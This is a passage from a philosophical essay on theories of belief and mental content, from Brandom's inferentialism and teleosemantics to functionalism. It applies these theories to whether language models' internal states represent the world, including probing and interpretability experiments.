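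Acknowledging a commitment partly consists in being disposed to speak and act in certain ways, so this part of Brandom's account is close to the functional-role view. Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, a professor who sincerely claims that all races are equally intelligent but whose grading does not fit that claim, is a difficult case for Brandom. He can say that she has committed herself to the claim and is failing to live up to it. He can also say that she acknowledges an incompatible commitment in how she grades, since his theory allows people to have incompatible commitments. But the theory doesn't specify how much of a person's behaviour has to fit a claim before she counts as acknowledging it, and this is the point in dispute when people disagree about whether Juliet believes what she says.

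### Claiming something *of* a coin

The account so far covers beliefs *that* something is so. To explain how such beliefs are *about* things, Brandom looks at how people report what others believe.

Suppose that Ruth now picks a brown penny out of a dish and says, without testing it, "The coin from the dish is copper." Anil recognises the penny as one from his collection of plated steel coins. He can report what she said in two ways:

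- "Ruth claims *that* the coin from the dish is copper."
- "Ruth claims *of* this plated steel penny that it is copper."

The first kind of report is called *de dicto* (Latin for "about what is said") and the second *de re* ("about the thing"). In the first, Anil uses words that Ruth would accept. In the second, he uses her word "copper" for what she claims, but his own description of the thing she claims it about. Ruth would not accept that description, and she has not contradicted herself by calling a steel coin copper. According to Brandom's *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, a *de re* report separates two people's commitments. Anil attributes to Ruth the commitment expressed after "that", and he undertakes the commitment that the thing she is talking about is a plated steel penny.

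Reports of the second kind help people with different beliefs learn from one another. Suppose Ruth says that the coin from the dish is worth five hundred pounds. Anil knows that it is the penny his neighbour lost, so he can tell the neighbour that Ruth thinks the lost penny is valuable. He has combined what Ruth said with something only he knew. Brandom thinks that this is what talk of aboutness is for. When we ask what a claim is about, we are asking how to describe its subject in our own terms, so that we can use the claim as a premise or say what is wrong with it.

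This is also Brandom's answer to a problem about communication. If the content of "The coin is copper" depends on what follows from it, and Ruth and Anil disagree about what follows, they may seem to mean different things by the same sentence. One solution is that only a few special inferences determine the meaning of "copper". *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* (Whiting) explains that Brandom rejects this solution and appeals to *de re* reports instead. Ruth and Anil can communicate because each can tell which coin the other means, even if they would describe it differently.

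This seems to work better for "the coin" than for "copper". Anil can identify the coin in his own terms, but to understand Ruth he also has to know what she is saying about it, and her use of "copper" may license inferences that his does not. Brandom can reply that Anil holds Ruth to what he thinks follows from a coin's being copper, not to what she infers. They are then talking about the same metal, but only from Anil's point of view, and Ruth may see what they share differently.

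A related dispute concerns how far a person's own understanding determines what she believes. The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that the content of someone's beliefs depends partly on how her community uses words, even words she only half understands. Loeffler (2013), in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, argues that Brandom's account of belief reports, taken alone, would provide a new reply to Burge. But Loeffler thinks the rest of Brandom's theory, including scorekeeping, rules out that reply.

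### From disagreement to error

Anil thinks that Ruth is wrong about the penny, but so far this is only his opinion. Ruth might keep a score on which Anil is wrong. If every commitment depends on people's attitudes, it is hard to see how the theory can allow that everyone could be mistaken.

Brandom approaches this by comparing two claims:

1. The coin is copper.
2. I am entitled to claim that the coin is copper.

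In ordinary circumstances, Ruth would be willing to assert the second whenever she was willing to assert the first. A theory that explained meaning only by when it is appropriate to assert a sentence would have trouble distinguishing the two sentences. But the two are incompatible with different things. "Ruth was never born" is incompatible with Ruth's being entitled to say anything, but compatible with the coin's being copper. If the coin is a fake that has passed every test Ruth could reasonably carry out, it isn't copper, but she may still be entitled to say that it is.

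The same method distinguishes "The coin is copper" from "I am committed to the claim that the coin is copper". Ruth has to examine the coin to become entitled to the first claim, but she can become entitled to the second just by remembering what she said a minute ago.

We can extend the test from one person to everybody. "Rational beings never evolved" is incompatible with anyone's being committed or entitled to anything, but compatible with a certain hill containing copper. So the claim that the hill contains copper is not about what people think or would be entitled to say. Brandom concludes that people can make claims whose correctness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, even though their practice of making and challenging claims gives those claims their content.

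This also lets Anil think of himself as he thinks of Ruth. He can distinguish between what he is committed to and what is so, and admit that he may be wrong about the penny. *Facts norms and normative facts* is Brandom's reply to a critic who doubted that a social theory of language could account for objectivity. In it, he says that his explanation depends on three things working together: the difference between attributing a commitment and undertaking one, the difference between commitment and entitlement, and the fact that perception and action confront people with incompatible commitments. The dark bulb was an example of the third, because Ruth expected the coin to conduct and what she saw led her to say the opposite.

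The argument about incompatibilities shows that Brandom can distinguish a claim about a coin from a claim about people, but not that the incompatibilities people recognise are the right ones. It also assumes that we already understand sentences such as "Rational beings never evolved". Critics have asked whether Brandom can explain commitments without assuming that people already have contentful thoughts.

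### Why the parrot and the sorting machine do not judge

The parrot and the sorting machine both respond to coins fairly reliably. Brandom thinks this is not enough for judgment. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing* he distinguishes *sentience*, which is being awake and aware as a cat is, from *sapience*, which is understanding. Both differ from the mere ability to respond reliably to differences, which we share with thermostats and land mines. The parrot is sentient and the sorting machine is not, but Brandom would not call either sapient.

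Brandom's explanation is that the parrot does not know what it would be committing itself to. Someone who asserts that a swatch of cloth is red commits herself to its being coloured and not green. She has to know at least some of these consequences to understand the claim. A parrot can make the same sounds without committing itself to anything. In the coin example, the parrot would be just as ready to say "This coin is copper" after a magnet had picked it up.

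The sorting machine also drops the coin into a bin, but this is a causal effect, not a consequence that follows from the label by inference. A broken spring would change where the coin lands without anyone having made a mistake in reasoning. If the machine dropped a coin into the copper bin and printed "This coin is zinc" on the label, an engineer would say that it had broken down, and would not ask it to withdraw either the label or the sorting.

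The engineer could make the case harder by adding a program that prints "This coin conducts electricity" after every "This coin is copper" and never prints "copper" and "zinc" on the same label. The machine would then produce some of the right sentences in the right order, but it still would not treat any label as needing a reason, or give one up because it conflicted with another. In Brandom's terms, it would handle what follows from a claim but not entitlement to the claim. The parrot fails for much the same reason, so the argument is not specific to machines.

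Brandom requires a speaker to know *some* of a claim's consequences, which leaves it vague how many she must know. A four-year-old who calls a coin copper may know that it is not gold and little else. We usually treat her as having made a claim, partly because she will learn the rest from people who correct her. This suggests that whether a speaker has committed herself may depend on whether others are right to hold her to what she says, as well as on what she can already do.

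### When one more premise spoils an inference

Under Brandom's definition of entailment in terms of incompatibility, adding premises never removes a conclusion, because it can only add to what is ruled out. For example, if a coin's being wooden is incompatible with its being copper, it is also incompatible with its being copper and varnished. This property, called *monotonicity*, limits the definition because much ordinary reasoning lacks it. If the coin closing a circuit is copper, the bulb should light, but if the coin is also thickly varnished, the bulb should stay dark.

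Brandom and Ulf Hlobil developed a theory that allows for this in their book *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024). They give denial the same standing as assertion. In *Roles and Reasons*, a handout for a 2025 lecture, Brandom says that speakers commit themselves to accepting some claims and rejecting others. People challenge someone's entitlement to a commitment by citing what is incompatible with it, and defend that entitlement by citing what implies the commitment.

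Hlobil and Brandom use this to say what makes an implication good. A set of premises implies a conclusion when it is out of bounds to accept all the premises while rejecting the conclusion, meaning nobody could be entitled to do so. The Topos Institute, a mathematics research institute, illustrates the definition with tables in *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024), its exposition of the book. In its example, "It's a cat" implies "It has four legs", but no longer does so when the premise "It lost a leg" is added. The table below applies the same method to a coin that Ruth has placed in a circuit with a bulb and a working battery.

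| Accepted | Rejected | Is the combination out of bounds? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is copper | The bulb lights | Yes | Good implication |
| The coin is copper; the coin is thickly varnished | The bulb lights | No | The new premise has defeated it |
| The coin is copper; the coin is thickly varnished; the wires touch bare metal where someone scraped the varnish off | The bulb lights | Yes | Good implication again |
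| The bulb lights | The coin is copper | No | No implication, since steel also conducts |
| The coin is copper; the coin is solid steel | Nothing | Yes | The two premises are incompatible |

The last row shows how the theory deals with incompatibility. Two claims are incompatible if accepting both is out of bounds, whatever else one rejects.

To get from such a table to the content of a sentence, Hlobil and Brandom look at how an implication holds up when we add things to it. Brandom, in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons*, a set of lecture slides from June 2025, calls this its *range of subjunctive robustness*. If Γ is the set of premises and Δ the set of conclusions, the range consists of all the pairs of additions that leave a good implication:

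RSR(Γ, Δ) = {(X, Y) : Γ together with X implies Δ together with Y}.

When there are several conclusions, the implication is good if it is out of bounds to accept all the premises and reject every conclusion. For the first row of the table, the range includes adding "It is Tuesday" to the premises but not adding "The coin is thickly varnished" alone. An implication that isn't good also has a range, which consists of whatever additions would make it good. For the second row, the range includes adding that someone scraped the varnish off.

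The content of a sentence then consists of its role as a premise and its role as a conclusion. Its role as a premise comes from all the good implications in which it helps to support something, and its role as a conclusion comes from all those in which other things support it. Two sentences have the same content if we can exchange them in either position without turning a good implication into a bad one. Someone who understands "The coin is copper" therefore knows something about which further facts would matter, such as that varnish could keep the bulb dark but the day of the week could not.

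On this theory, logical words let people express the inferences they already make, a view Brandom calls *logical expressivism*. Ruth and Anil might treat "The coin is copper" as implying "The bulb lights" before they have the word "if". Once they have it, Ruth can say "If the coin is copper, the bulb will light", and Anil can disagree. The rule for "if" is that some premises imply "if *A* then *B*" exactly when those premises together with *A* imply *B*. The word "not" swaps a sentence's roles as premise and conclusion, so "not *A*" works as a premise in the way that *A* works as a conclusion. Horty (2026), reviewing the book, says that combining logical expressivism with an inferential theory of content is distinctive of Brandom's approach.

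Hlobil and Brandom's rules work even when implications cannot always be chained together. In Brandom's example, "Tweety is a penguin" implies "Tweety is a bird", and "Tweety is a bird" implies "Tweety flies", but "Tweety is a penguin" does not imply "Tweety flies". The rules require only that accepting and rejecting the same claim be out of bounds. If we start with no material inferences, the rules give exactly the results of classical logic.

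The initial list of good implications has to come from the people who use the sentences, not from the theory. A community that thought copper was an insulator could draw up its own list, and the construction would assign the community's word for copper an equally definite role. Brandom has to rely on perception and action to correct the list, as when someone in that community picks up a copper wire she thinks is safe and gets a shock.

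## Content as representation: information, causes and biological function

Philosophers who favour the representational view start from causal contact between a creature and its surroundings. For example, anyone who picks up a live copper wire gets a shock, whatever her community says about copper. These philosophers think such contact can give inner states content without the practice of making claims and giving reasons, which came later.

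### The case for starting with representation

Many creatures seem to think without making claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that thinking creatures appear to have evolved before systems of communication did, that human infants appear to represent a good deal before they can talk, and that some thinking animals may not be social at all. Brandom can reply that such creatures have only practical intentionality, the directedness involved in dealing skillfully with things. But practical intentionality needs an explanation too, and the representational view offers one.

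Much of what happens inside a person is *subpersonal*, meaning that it is done by parts of her rather than by her as a whole. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the brain's primary visual area that fire when an edge is in view. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, these neurons fire although there is no edge. We would naturally call this misrepresentation, even if the person knows about the illusion and judges that no edge is there.

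The representational view also explains content without using terms such as "entitled", which seem to need explaining too. It appeals to causes, correlations and evolutionary histories, which exist whether or not anyone judges anyone to be right.

Representation also helps explain why thinking gets people what they want. If the chemist needs copper wire and believes there is some in the top drawer, she opens that drawer, and she finds the wire only if her belief is true. Commitment theorists can agree that true beliefs make actions succeed, so this link between truth and success doesn't by itself show what gives a belief its content, but it fits well with the idea that a belief is an inner state whose function is to match the world.

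### Information and the disjunction problem

Frogs flick out their tongues at passing flies, and also at small lead pellets that an experimenter throws past them. Let *F* be the state of the frog's visual system that flies and pellets both cause, and that triggers the tongue. A theory of content should specify what *F* represents and whether the frog is mistaken about the pellet.

On the simplest causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Since both flies and pellets cause *F*, *F* would represent flies or pellets, and the frog would never be wrong. Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*, so called because one can always add a mistaken cause to the content with an "or". The theory has a similar problem with distance. A fly causes a pattern of light on the frog's retina, and the pattern causes *F*, so *F* might represent the pattern and not the fly.

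The American philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), appealed to information instead of bare causation. On his definition, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *G* if and only if

P(*s* is *G* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *G* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows. In other words, the signal makes it certain that *s* is *G*, and the receiver's knowledge alone did not. Dretske required certainty because a weaker standard would let information leak away along a chain. Suppose that 90 per cent were enough, that *F* makes a certain retinal pattern 90 per cent likely, and that the pattern makes a fly 90 per cent likely. *F* might then make a fly only 81 per cent likely. It would carry information about the pattern, and the pattern about the fly, but *F* would carry none about the fly.

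The drawback of this definition is that information can't be false. If pellets in the frog's surroundings can also set off *F*, then *F* doesn't carry the information that a fly is there, even when one is. Dretske's first solution was that a state gets its content while the creature is learning, when a teacher makes sure that only the right things set it off, and that errors become possible once the lessons stop. Fodor objected that if a pellet would have set off the state during the lessons, the state carried only the information that there was a fly or a pellet. The solution also doesn't help with frogs, because their snapping is innate.

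In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied more on function. Suppose a bumblebee stings a young toad, and afterwards the toad keeps its tongue in whenever it sees something striped and buzzing. Seeing such things triggers a state in the toad that now controls its tongue because that state indicated bees, so indicating bees has become the state's function. The state fails to perform this function when a harmless striped fly triggers it. Dretske thought that beliefs come from learning like this and not from inherited wiring, so he would not have counted *F* as a belief. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) argues that his functions are not enough for belief even when learning produces them.

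### Fodor: when one cause depends on another

Fodor wanted to allow for error without relying on a creature's past. Take the chemist's thought of copper, which copper causes but polished brass sometimes causes too. On Fodor's theory, the thought represents copper if three things are true:

1. It is a law that copper causes the thought.
2. Brass causes the thought only because copper does.
3. Copper does not cause the thought because brass does.

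We can test this by imagining each connection broken. If copper had never prompted the thought, brass wouldn't prompt it either, because brass does so only when someone mistakes it for copper. But if brass were blue, and so no longer mistaken for copper, copper would still prompt the thought. Fodor called this one-way relation *asymmetric dependence*. According to *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols*, the dependence holds between laws. It therefore doesn't matter whether this chemist saw brass or copper first.

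The frog is a harder case because flies and pellets set off *F* in the same way, so a change to the frog's eyes that stopped one from setting off *F* would also stop the other. Neither connection depends on the other, and both depend on *F*'s response to small, dark, moving things. Fodor accepted that *F* therefore represents small, dark, moving things, which means that a frog that swallows lead pellets has not misrepresented anything.

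This result may be tolerable for frogs. A more general difficulty is explaining why brass's effect on the chemist depends on copper's. A theory of content cannot assume the obvious answer, that she uses the thought to think about copper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the recurring problem for causal theories, and says that philosophers have not agreed on a way to pick out, without relying on meaning, the causes that fix content.

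### Millikan: what a state is for

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan starts from biology. An item's *proper function* is the effect whose past occurrence explains why items of its kind still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we still have hearts because past hearts pumped blood. *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that an item may be unable to perform its proper function, as when a malformed heart can't pump blood. An item doesn't have to succeed often either. Fertilising an egg is the proper function of sperm, though very few do it.

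*Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that, on Millikan's theory, a representation stands between a *producer* and a *consumer* that evolved to work together. The producer of *F* is the frog's visual system, and the consumer is the mechanism that flicks the tongue and swallows the catch. What *F* represents depends on what had to be true for the consumer to do its job on the past occasions that explain why frogs still have that mechanism. Flicking the tongue fed frogs only when there was something edible in its path, so *F* represents food. When a frog snaps at an inedible pellet, *F* is false, even if the frog has spent its life in a laboratory and has never seen anything but pellets.

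The same method works for signals between animals. Vervet monkeys climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. *Teleosemantics* argues that these responses determine what the calls represent. The first call is true when climbing a tree is the right response for survival, which is when a leopard is nearby.

Millikan's theory has trouble choosing between descriptions that have always applied to the same things. The things that fed the frog's ancestors were all at once flies, food, packets of protein, and small, dark, moving things. Fodor objected that selection favors frogs that eat flies no matter how we describe what they eat. Millikan can rule out "small, dark, moving thing", because being small and dark never nourished a frog. It is less clear how she could choose between "fly", "food" and "packet of protein".

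Karen Neander also based content on function, but on the function of the system that produces the representation. The frog's eye evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things, and it did so when the pellet went past. On her theory the frog's visual system made no mistake, although it would make one if it fired when nothing was there. Millikan and Neander can agree about all the biology and still disagree about whether *F* is false.

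| Theory | What *F* represents | Is the pellet a mistake? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest causal theory | Flies or pellets | No | It leaves no room for error |
| Dretske's later theory, extended to inherited states | Whatever *F* indicated when it came to control the tongue | Yes, if that was flies | *F* may only ever have indicated small, dark, moving things |
| Fodor | Small, dark, moving things | No | Explaining the dependence without assuming content |
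| Millikan | Food | Yes | Several descriptions fit the same history |
| Neander | Small, dark, moving things | No | The content leaves out why *F* was useful |

The problem is worse for human thought. A child can think of copper without thinking of the element with atomic number 29, but the two have the same effects and the same history, so neither effects nor history can explain the difference. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan says that no existing informational or biological theory picks out content as fine-grained and definite as we assume thoughts to have. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misplaced if we treat these theories as scientific explanations of behaviour. That seems reasonable for frogs, since "food" and "packet of protein" predict the same snapping. It works less well for the child, because the difference shows up in how she answers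 our questions.

### A standard that nobody has to accept

Millikan's most important claim for the dispute with Brandom is that there can be a right and a wrong way to do something even if no one holds anyone to it. Millikan (1990) argues for this in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, using the example of male hoverflies. When a male sees a female, he turns by an amount that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye, which puts him on course to meet her rather than flying straight at her.

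Suppose no ancestor of a male hoverfly ever saw an image move at one particular speed. The ancestors' behaviour then fits both the usual rule for turning and a rule that makes an exception for that speed. Millikan argues that the past still determines how he ought to turn if he meets that speed, because only the usual rule explains why past males caught females and left descendants. The exception never contributed to their success. A male that breaks the usual rule at the new speed has therefore failed, even though no hoverfly ever understood or endorsed the rule. She thinks that the mechanisms by which people form beliefs are for producing true beliefs in much the same sense.

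For Brandom, a standard of this kind leaves out the thinker's own responsibility for what she thinks. The frog's *F* triggers a movement but supports no conclusions, and a frog that has swallowed a pellet cannot take *F* back. Brandom would also say that inference is needed to settle what a response is about. In one of his examples, a physicist has learned to report a mu-meson, a subatomic particle, as soon as she sees a hooked trail in a cloud chamber. The particle causes the trail, and the trail causes the report. Her report is about the particle rather than the trail because of what she would infer from it, such as claims about the particle's mass.

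Millikan's supporters can answer that reasoning and changing one's mind also have functions, which come from a history of selection or learning. If so, the physicist's inferences belong to a larger system whose function is to represent the world accurately, and she fails by that system's standard when she ignores a conflict. The two sides would then mostly agree about what she does. They would still disagree about whether "the heart ought to pump" and "she ought to withdraw her claim" use "ought" in the same sense, and some philosophers doubt that correctness is a norm in either case.

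### Whether text connects a language model to the world

Unlike frogs, language models do not see flies or catch them. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), two castaways on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages without knowing any English, and eventually cuts the cable and answers in the castaways' place. Most people feel that the octopus's messages about coconuts have only the meaning that the castaways read into them.

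Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether language models are in the same position. A model computes with *vectors*, which are lists of numbers. The *vector grounding problem* is how these vectors could be about anything in the world, independently of how people interpret them. Linking the vectors for words to vectors for pictures or to entries in a database does not help, because that only connects one representation to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the vectors must carry information about the world and have the function of doing so.

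They argue that text supplies the information. People write about copper because of their dealings with copper, so the patterns in their writing reflect how copper behaves. This connection is indirect, but most people's connection to enriched uranium is also indirect, and they can still think about it. *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* (Gomes and Shyam 2024) similarly argues that knowledge does not require direct contact with its object, since earlier knowledge can serve as evidence for new knowledge.

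Leighton points out that it takes a further argument to show that a causal connection to the world does not "wash out" as it passes from perceivers to speakers, then to texts, and finally to statistical training. Whether the connection survives depends on the theory. By Dretske's strict definition, the information is lost, because people write many false things about copper and nothing in a model makes the truth certain, though a looser correlation can survive. Fodor's theory suggests that a model's vectors represent the word "copper" and not the metal, because if we hold a trained model fixed and imagine that copper no longer leads people to write "copper", the word would still produce the same vectors.

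### Whether training can do the work of selection

The second requirement is function. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that although success at predicting the next token, the first goal of training, depends only on text, a system may predict text by keeping track of something else. Their clearest evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2023 that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. Neel Nanda and colleagues then altered those numbers so that one player's disc registered as the other's, and the network's predictions changed to match the altered board.

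Training preserved the states that tracked the board because tracking it improved the predictions. This is close to Millikan's account of why frogs still have *F*. However, Othello has a few exact rules, and the game records obey them. For ordinary text, Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that prediction may give states such functions in limited areas.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have more confidence in the later stage of training, which rewards answers that human judges prefer. If the judges prefer true answers, a state that helps produce them persists for that reason. It has then acquired the function of carrying information about the world, and it may be failing in that function when the model gives a false answer. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model has intentionality, since models are already impressive without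 it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a model is and whether its states are about anything are separate matters, and that some very simple organisms have states with content.

A more serious difficulty is that judges reward answers that *seem* true to them. These answers are usually true, but where truth and acceptance differ, the model's score depends on what the judges accept. A state in the model may therefore persist because it helped produce answers that judges accepted, rather than because those answers were true. The frog's state could be about food or about small, dark, moving things, and the model's state could likewise be about what is true or about what judges accept. The problem is less serious where software can check the answer, for example by running a program the model has written to see whether it works.

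Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory also implies that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for content. In a robot system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps that the robot carries out. Nobody trains the model on whether the steps succeed, so the body gives the model's states no new functions.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. With it, the sentence "This coin is copper" would at least have content in its own right and not only through its readers. But Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this would not amount to understanding or knowledge, just as a neuron that represents an edge knows nothing about edges.

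### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject the argument that a language model cannot believe anything because all it does is predict tokens. They say it confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, yet people keep track of the truth about many things. A model might likewise mark sentences internally as true or false and use those marks to produce its output.

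This is difficult to find out from behaviour alone. We can pay people for accurate forecasts to get their honest opinions, but a model has no obvious use for money. However, researchers can read and change every number inside a model. They often use a *probe*, a small separate program that takes the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence and uses them to predict whether the sentence is true. Researchers train the probe on sentences they know to be true or false and test it on others.

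Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for counting what a probe finds as a belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that did well by this standard, but their sentences included no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would give, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had detected a property that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth. Other properties could mislead a probe in the same way, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.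 Researchers therefore face a version of the disjunction problem.

*Coherence* means that the state treats related sentences consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent state should mark only one of the two as true. Collin Burns and colleagues used coherence in 2022 to find candidate beliefs without giving the probe labels for which sentences were true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also failed when they reworded sentences with negations. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe may be coherent too.

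*Uniformity* means that one method of reading the state works across subjects, such as cities and numbers. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that truth seemed to lie along different directions in a model's internal space for "is in" and "is not in" sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this weak evidence against uniformity. They also admit that the standard is partly for our convenience, since a model could track truth in a piecemeal way that is hard for us to read.

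*Use* means that the model relies on the state as a believer relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing the numbers that seemed to encode truth while a model classified statements, and this made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a more demanding test. Suppose we shift a model's state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and then ask the model what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief about umbrellas.

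Experiments on stored facts have had similarly mixed results. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes work from 2022 in which Kevin Meng and colleagues located the part of a model that mattered most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". After they edited that part so that the model answered "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. This looks like a change of belief, but the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower", a connection that a person who had changed her mind would probably have made.

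All of these experiments are at least two years old, and developers have since replaced the tested models. The results are better evidence about what the methods can detect than about whether current models have beliefs.

### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers relates probing to Dretske's theory, because both concern the information a state carries. He relates intervention to Millikan's, because testing how a state affects later processing is similar to looking at its consumer. He thinks a good theory of content will probably need both information and use, because information works well for perception and use works better for abstract concepts such as democracy.

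He also points out that finding a concept in a model falls far short of finding a belief. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network to re-describe the internal states of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The second network had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable to people, although Claude did much of the interpreting. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activity, Claude talked about the bridge constantly.

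This shows that the model represents the bridge, but not what it represents about the bridge. In Chalmers's example, the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We would also have to know the system's attitude to the content, since it could take a disaster to have happened, merely suppose that it has, or have it as a goal. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on detecting how a model combines concepts. Their probes could distinguish representing Greg as living in Italy from just representing Greg and Italy, but only for a small set of sentence types. Chalmers thinks that goals and probabilities remain much harder to detect. His long-term aim is a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes and their contents.

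Chalmers avoids some disputes about minds by speaking of *generalized* attitudes. Even a thermostat could have these, representing the temperature as 60 degrees and having 70 degrees as its goal. He also thinks there are several notions of belief, so some disagreements about whether a system *really* believes something are partly about words. This approach is useful for engineers, who need to predict what a system will do, but it does not settle whether a model's state has content in its own right.

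On a historical theory, inspecting a model cannot show whether it represents anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose weights happen, by chance, to be identical to those of a trained model. They conclude that the untrained network represents nothing, because nothing selected its states. Yet every probe and intervention would give the same results for both networks. If the trained model met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for believing that the coin is copper, the untrained one would too.

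## Belief as causal role or as a pattern seen by an interpreter

Many philosophers would treat the accidental network and the trained one alike. They explain belief by what a state does now or by how the whole system behaves, and the two networks are the same in both respects.

The views often called functionalism answer different questions. David Lewis asked what makes a state a belief rather than a hope or a headache, and answered that it is the state's typical causes and effects. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block asked what makes a thought a thought about copper, and answered that it is the thought's role in reasoning, perception and action. Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and Eric Schwitzgebel hold that someone believes the coin is copper if what she does, or would do, fits the right overall pattern. They don't require any particular state inside her to produce the pattern.

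### States that do the job of beliefs

In a 1972 paper, Lewis compared ordinary talk about the mind to a detective's theory of a crime. The detective says that X, Y and Z plotted the murder, that X had once been the victim's partner, and so on, without identifying them. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard fit the story, they are X, Y and Z.

Everyone knows some truths about beliefs and desires, such as that someone who looks at a coin in good light tends to believe it is there, and that someone who wants copper and believes the coin is copper tends to take it. Lewis replaced the mental words in these truths with placeholders and kept the words for what people see and do. On his theory, beliefs and desires are whichever brain states fit the placeholders. Because the theory introduces them all together, Lewis could say that beliefs work with desires without first defining either.

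The causal-role view explains how a physical state could be a belief and allows for odd cases. Lewis later imagined a madman whose pain comes from exercise and turns his thoughts to mathematics. He is still in pain, because he is in the state that plays pain's usual role in other people. To find a belief's content, Lewis asked which beliefs and desires would make the most sense of the behaviour that such states typically cause. His account of content was therefore close to Davidson's, which is one reason people conflate these views.

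### Thoughts and the inferences around them

Harman and Block's approach works especially well for logical words. Nothing in the world corresponds to "and" in the way that copper corresponds to "copper". But we can say that a thought has the form "*A* and *B*" because a person who has it readily infers both *A* and *B* from it, and forms it when she accepts both. The approach also distinguishes believing that Hesperus is shining from believing that Phosphorus is, because the two beliefs lead to different further thoughts.

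Harman included perception and action in a thought's role, so the role of "copper" extends to the metal itself. Block divided content into a role inside the head and a reference to things in the world. If chemists on two planets reasoned identically about different metals that neither group could tell apart, Block would say their thoughts had the same role but referred to different things. For both philosophers, the role is causal and consists of the inferences people make or are disposed to make.

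### Patterns in what a believer does

Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from the assumption that it will act rationally on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. He called the last the *intentional stance*. If Ruth phones Anil and asks him to bring copper wire, we can predict that he will soon arrive with some. Someone who tracked every particle in Anil's body could predict his arrival too, but might not notice that he would still have come by bus if his car had broken down. Dennett thought that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance is a believer, and that the patterns we pick out from that stance are real.

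Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language. She cannot work out what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. She therefore has to assume that he is mostly right and mostly consistent, and work out both together. For Davidson, having beliefs means being interpretable in this way. He thought that only creatures with language can have beliefs, partly because a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. Dennett set no such condition, and treated even a thermostat as a limiting case of a believer.

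Schwitzgebel's version, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, is that to believe plaid dungarees are hideous is to have a certain profile of dispositions. The believer would call them hideous if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. This account needs neither an interpreter nor an assumption of rationality. On this view, beliefs are like personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but to be an extravert is just to be outgoing in enough ways.

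Schwitzgebel supports this by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose Trina believes the dungarees are hideous, while Jordan acts, feels and reasons just as she does but has a very different internal architecture. If we said that Jordan merely "schmelieves" it, we would want a third word for what Trina and Jordan share. That word would be more useful than either of the others, since we rarely know anything about a new acquaintance's architecture.

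Block devised a case in 1981 that separates these views from his own. In it, a machine stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. Its conversation is as good as a person's, so anyone who judges belief only by verbal behaviour has to call it a believer. Harman and Block can deny that it has beliefs, because nothing inside it plays an inferential role.

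### Brandom and the reasoner who is always wrong

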